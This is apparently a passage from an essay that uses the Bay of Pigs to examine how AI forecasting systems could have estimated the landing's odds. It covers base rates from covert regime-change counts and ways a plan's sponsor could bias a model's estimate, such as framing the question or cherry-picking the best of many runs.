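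A conditional forecast may also fail to estimate what a decision would cause. Suppose an outsider asks how likely Castro is to fall if Kennedy orders the landing. A good forecaster might reason that Kennedy would order it only if he had encouraging secret reports, so the order itself would be a reason to raise the odds. Kennedy could not use that estimate, because he already knew what reports he had. He needed to know what effect the landing would have, and forecasters are still working out how to answer such causal questions reliably.

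An AI system would probably repeat the failure of relying on second-hand information. The Joint Staff took its facts about the Brigade from a single CIA briefing, and a model with the same briefing would be no better informed, because it could not have inspected the troops. It might do better on facts that were already public. Preseen's system has read election results in Amharic and followed Vatican newsletters to answer tournament questions, so a similar system could well have found the *New York Times* front-page story about the training base.

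An AI system makes it easy to check how much an estimate depends on the sponsor's claims, because the staff can run it once with those claims and once without them. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system puts the chance of holding the beachhead at 80% using the CIA's description of the Brigade and at 50% treating the Brigade as an average force of new recruits. If the chance of a successful uprising is 40%, the overall estimate falls from 32% to 20%. Seeing both numbers would help a president judge how useful an inspection of the troops might be.

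When a success estimate is summarised, a number is more likely to be kept intact than the word "fair", but its condition and deadline can still be left out. Using another model to write the summary adds a risk. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, by Belém, Kelly and colleagues, studied how models interpret another person's expressions of doubt. According to Petridis and colleagues, it found that a model attaches a higher percentage to the same phrase when it rates the statement as true than when it rates it as false. People do this too, but much less. A model summarising the Chiefs' paper might therefore have turned "a fair chance" into a figure that partly reflected its own assessment of the plan, and Kennedy would have had no way to tell.

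The "fair chance" estimate applied to an earlier plan, and nobody seems to have produced new odds after the landing site changed in March. An AI system could have done so the same afternoon, and again when the date slipped and when Kennedy reduced the air strikes. Being able to quickly redo an estimate when the plan changes is probably the greatest practical advantage of using AI.

A model's revised odds might still have been too close to its original ones. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* cites a study that found models typically revise their forecasts too little and inconsistently when they receive new evidence. The staff would have to remember to request a new estimate, and they could guard against this problem by starting a fresh run that does not include the earlier one.

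Bissell, the plan's sponsor, cited the Chiefs' "fair chance" in support of his own "good chance". With an AI system, he could have produced the supporting estimate himself without lying. He could have described the Brigade's morale at length and mentioned its lack of amphibious training only briefly, or asked about a less demanding kind of success.

He could also simply have run the system many times. Suppose that its answers to the same question vary around 30%, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points, and follow a bell curve. The highest of 20 answers will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the middle:

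30 + 1.87 × 8 = 45, or 45%

A reader who sees only that answer would think the odds were close to even. The Joint Chiefs at least had to sign one paper. A leader would get the same protection from an AI system only if someone other than the sponsor wrote the question and kept a record of every run.

A long record of accurate forecasts would make this less worrying, but covert landings are too rare to provide one. Suppose a system gives every such landing a 30% chance of success and the true rate is 60%. An 80% chance of detecting the error would require about 17 landings, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if the system is right. Leaders would have to rely on the system's record on other kinds of questions, which might not apply to landings.

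### Choosing the comparison cases

Forecasters often begin with a base rate, which is how often similar attempts have succeeded. The best-known count for covert operations is in *Covert Regime Change* (2018) by Lindsey O'Rourke, a political scientist at Boston College. She searched archives for every US attempt to replace a foreign government during the Cold War. She found 70 between 1947 and 1989, 64 covert and six overt, according to *Rule by Secrecy* (2026), a review of the book.

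SoBrief's *Covert Regime Change*, an online summary, gives success rates of 39% for covert attempts and 66% for overt ones. The covert figure is consistent with War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2019), which quotes O'Rourke's finding that covert interventions failed "more than 60 percent of the time". The percentages imply 25 successes in 64 covert attempts and four in six overt ones. The table uses these counts to show how the base rate for the landing depends on which cases a forecaster chooses.

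| Comparison cases | Successes | Base rate |
|---|---|---|
| The 1954 coup in Guatemala | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Overt US attempts, 1947–1989 | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| All US attempts, 1947–1989 | 29 of 70 | 41% |
| Covert US attempts, 1947–1989 | 25 of 64 | 39% |

The CIA's planners had Guatemala in mind, but a single success is almost no evidence of how the next attempt will go. Adding two failures of the same kind would lower the success rate from 100% to 33%. An official who expected Kennedy to send in US forces if the landing failed might have thought the overt cases more relevant. There are only six overt cases, so even if they were a random sample, the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 90%.

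The 64 covert attempts are a better starting point because the margin of error is smaller (roughly 28% to 51%) and success is clearly defined as the fall of the target government. But O'Rourke counted assassinations, coups and secret aid to dissidents along with armed expeditions, and a plot among a president's own generals has little in common with an amphibious landing against an army of 32,000.

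Cuba was also a harder target than most. According to SoBrief, the covert operations that easily toppled governments tended to be in weak states with little international influence, such as Guatemala and the Dominican Republic. If ten of the 25 successes were of this sort and a forecaster left them out, the rate for the remaining cases would be:

15 / 54 = 0.28, or 28%

The ten is invented, but it shows how a forecaster could get Gray's odds or much more encouraging ones from the same book. An AI system also has to choose which cases to use, and it may do so in the middle of a long explanation, where few readers would notice. A leader should therefore ask which cases it used and how the figure would change with others.

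### Paragraph q as a machine estimate

An AI system might give the following estimate of the Trinidad plan instead of the Chiefs' "fair chance". The probabilities are illustrative, and the 40% for a revolt is the lower of the two figures McNamara recalled after the defeat.

> The chance that Fidel Castro will have lost control of the Cuban government by 1 September 1961 is about 28%, with a plausible range of 14% to 40%. This assumes that the Brigade lands at Trinidad by 31 March, after air strikes that day and the day before, and that no US forces fight. The estimate combines a 70% chance that the Brigade holds the beachhead for ten days with a 40% chance that a revolt then brings Castro down. Without a revolt or substantial further troops, the chance is close to zero. All information about the Brigade comes from the CIA, and nobody outside the agency has checked it. About 39% of covert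 US attempts to replace governments succeeded, but the easiest successes were against states weaker than Cuba. This estimate is void if the landing site changes, the landing takes place after 31 March, either day's air strikes are reduced or cancelled, or Castro is likely to learn the time and place in advance.

The central figure of 28% multiplies a 70% chance of holding the beachhead by a 40% chance of a successful revolt. The low end of the range assumes 55% and 25%, and the high end assumes 80% and 50%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the revolt. Varying only the chance of a revolt across its range moves the result from 17.5% to 35%, while varying only the chance of holding the beachhead moves it from 22% to 32%.

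Nobody could have used the 39% success rate in 1961, because it covers attempts up to 1989 and presumably counts the Bay of Pigs as a failure. Removing that case would raise the rate only slightly, to 25 in 63, or 40%. A forecaster at the time could have drawn only on attempts before 1961, and most of the officials involved did not know about all of those.

The range should also come with a warning that it may be wrong. In the cybersecurity tests, the models' ranges missed the true value in at least a fifth of cases, even though the models had many close comparisons to work from. A sponsor could also mislead by accurately quoting only one end of the range. For example, Bissell might have told Kennedy that the chance was "as high as 40%".

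The last paragraph of the estimate would have been the most useful in practice. Kennedy rejected Trinidad on 11 March, which would have voided the estimate five weeks before the landing. The inspectors' reported odds against surprise would have cast doubt on it a day earlier. By 17 April all four conditions had failed, so the 28% would not have applied to the landing that took place.
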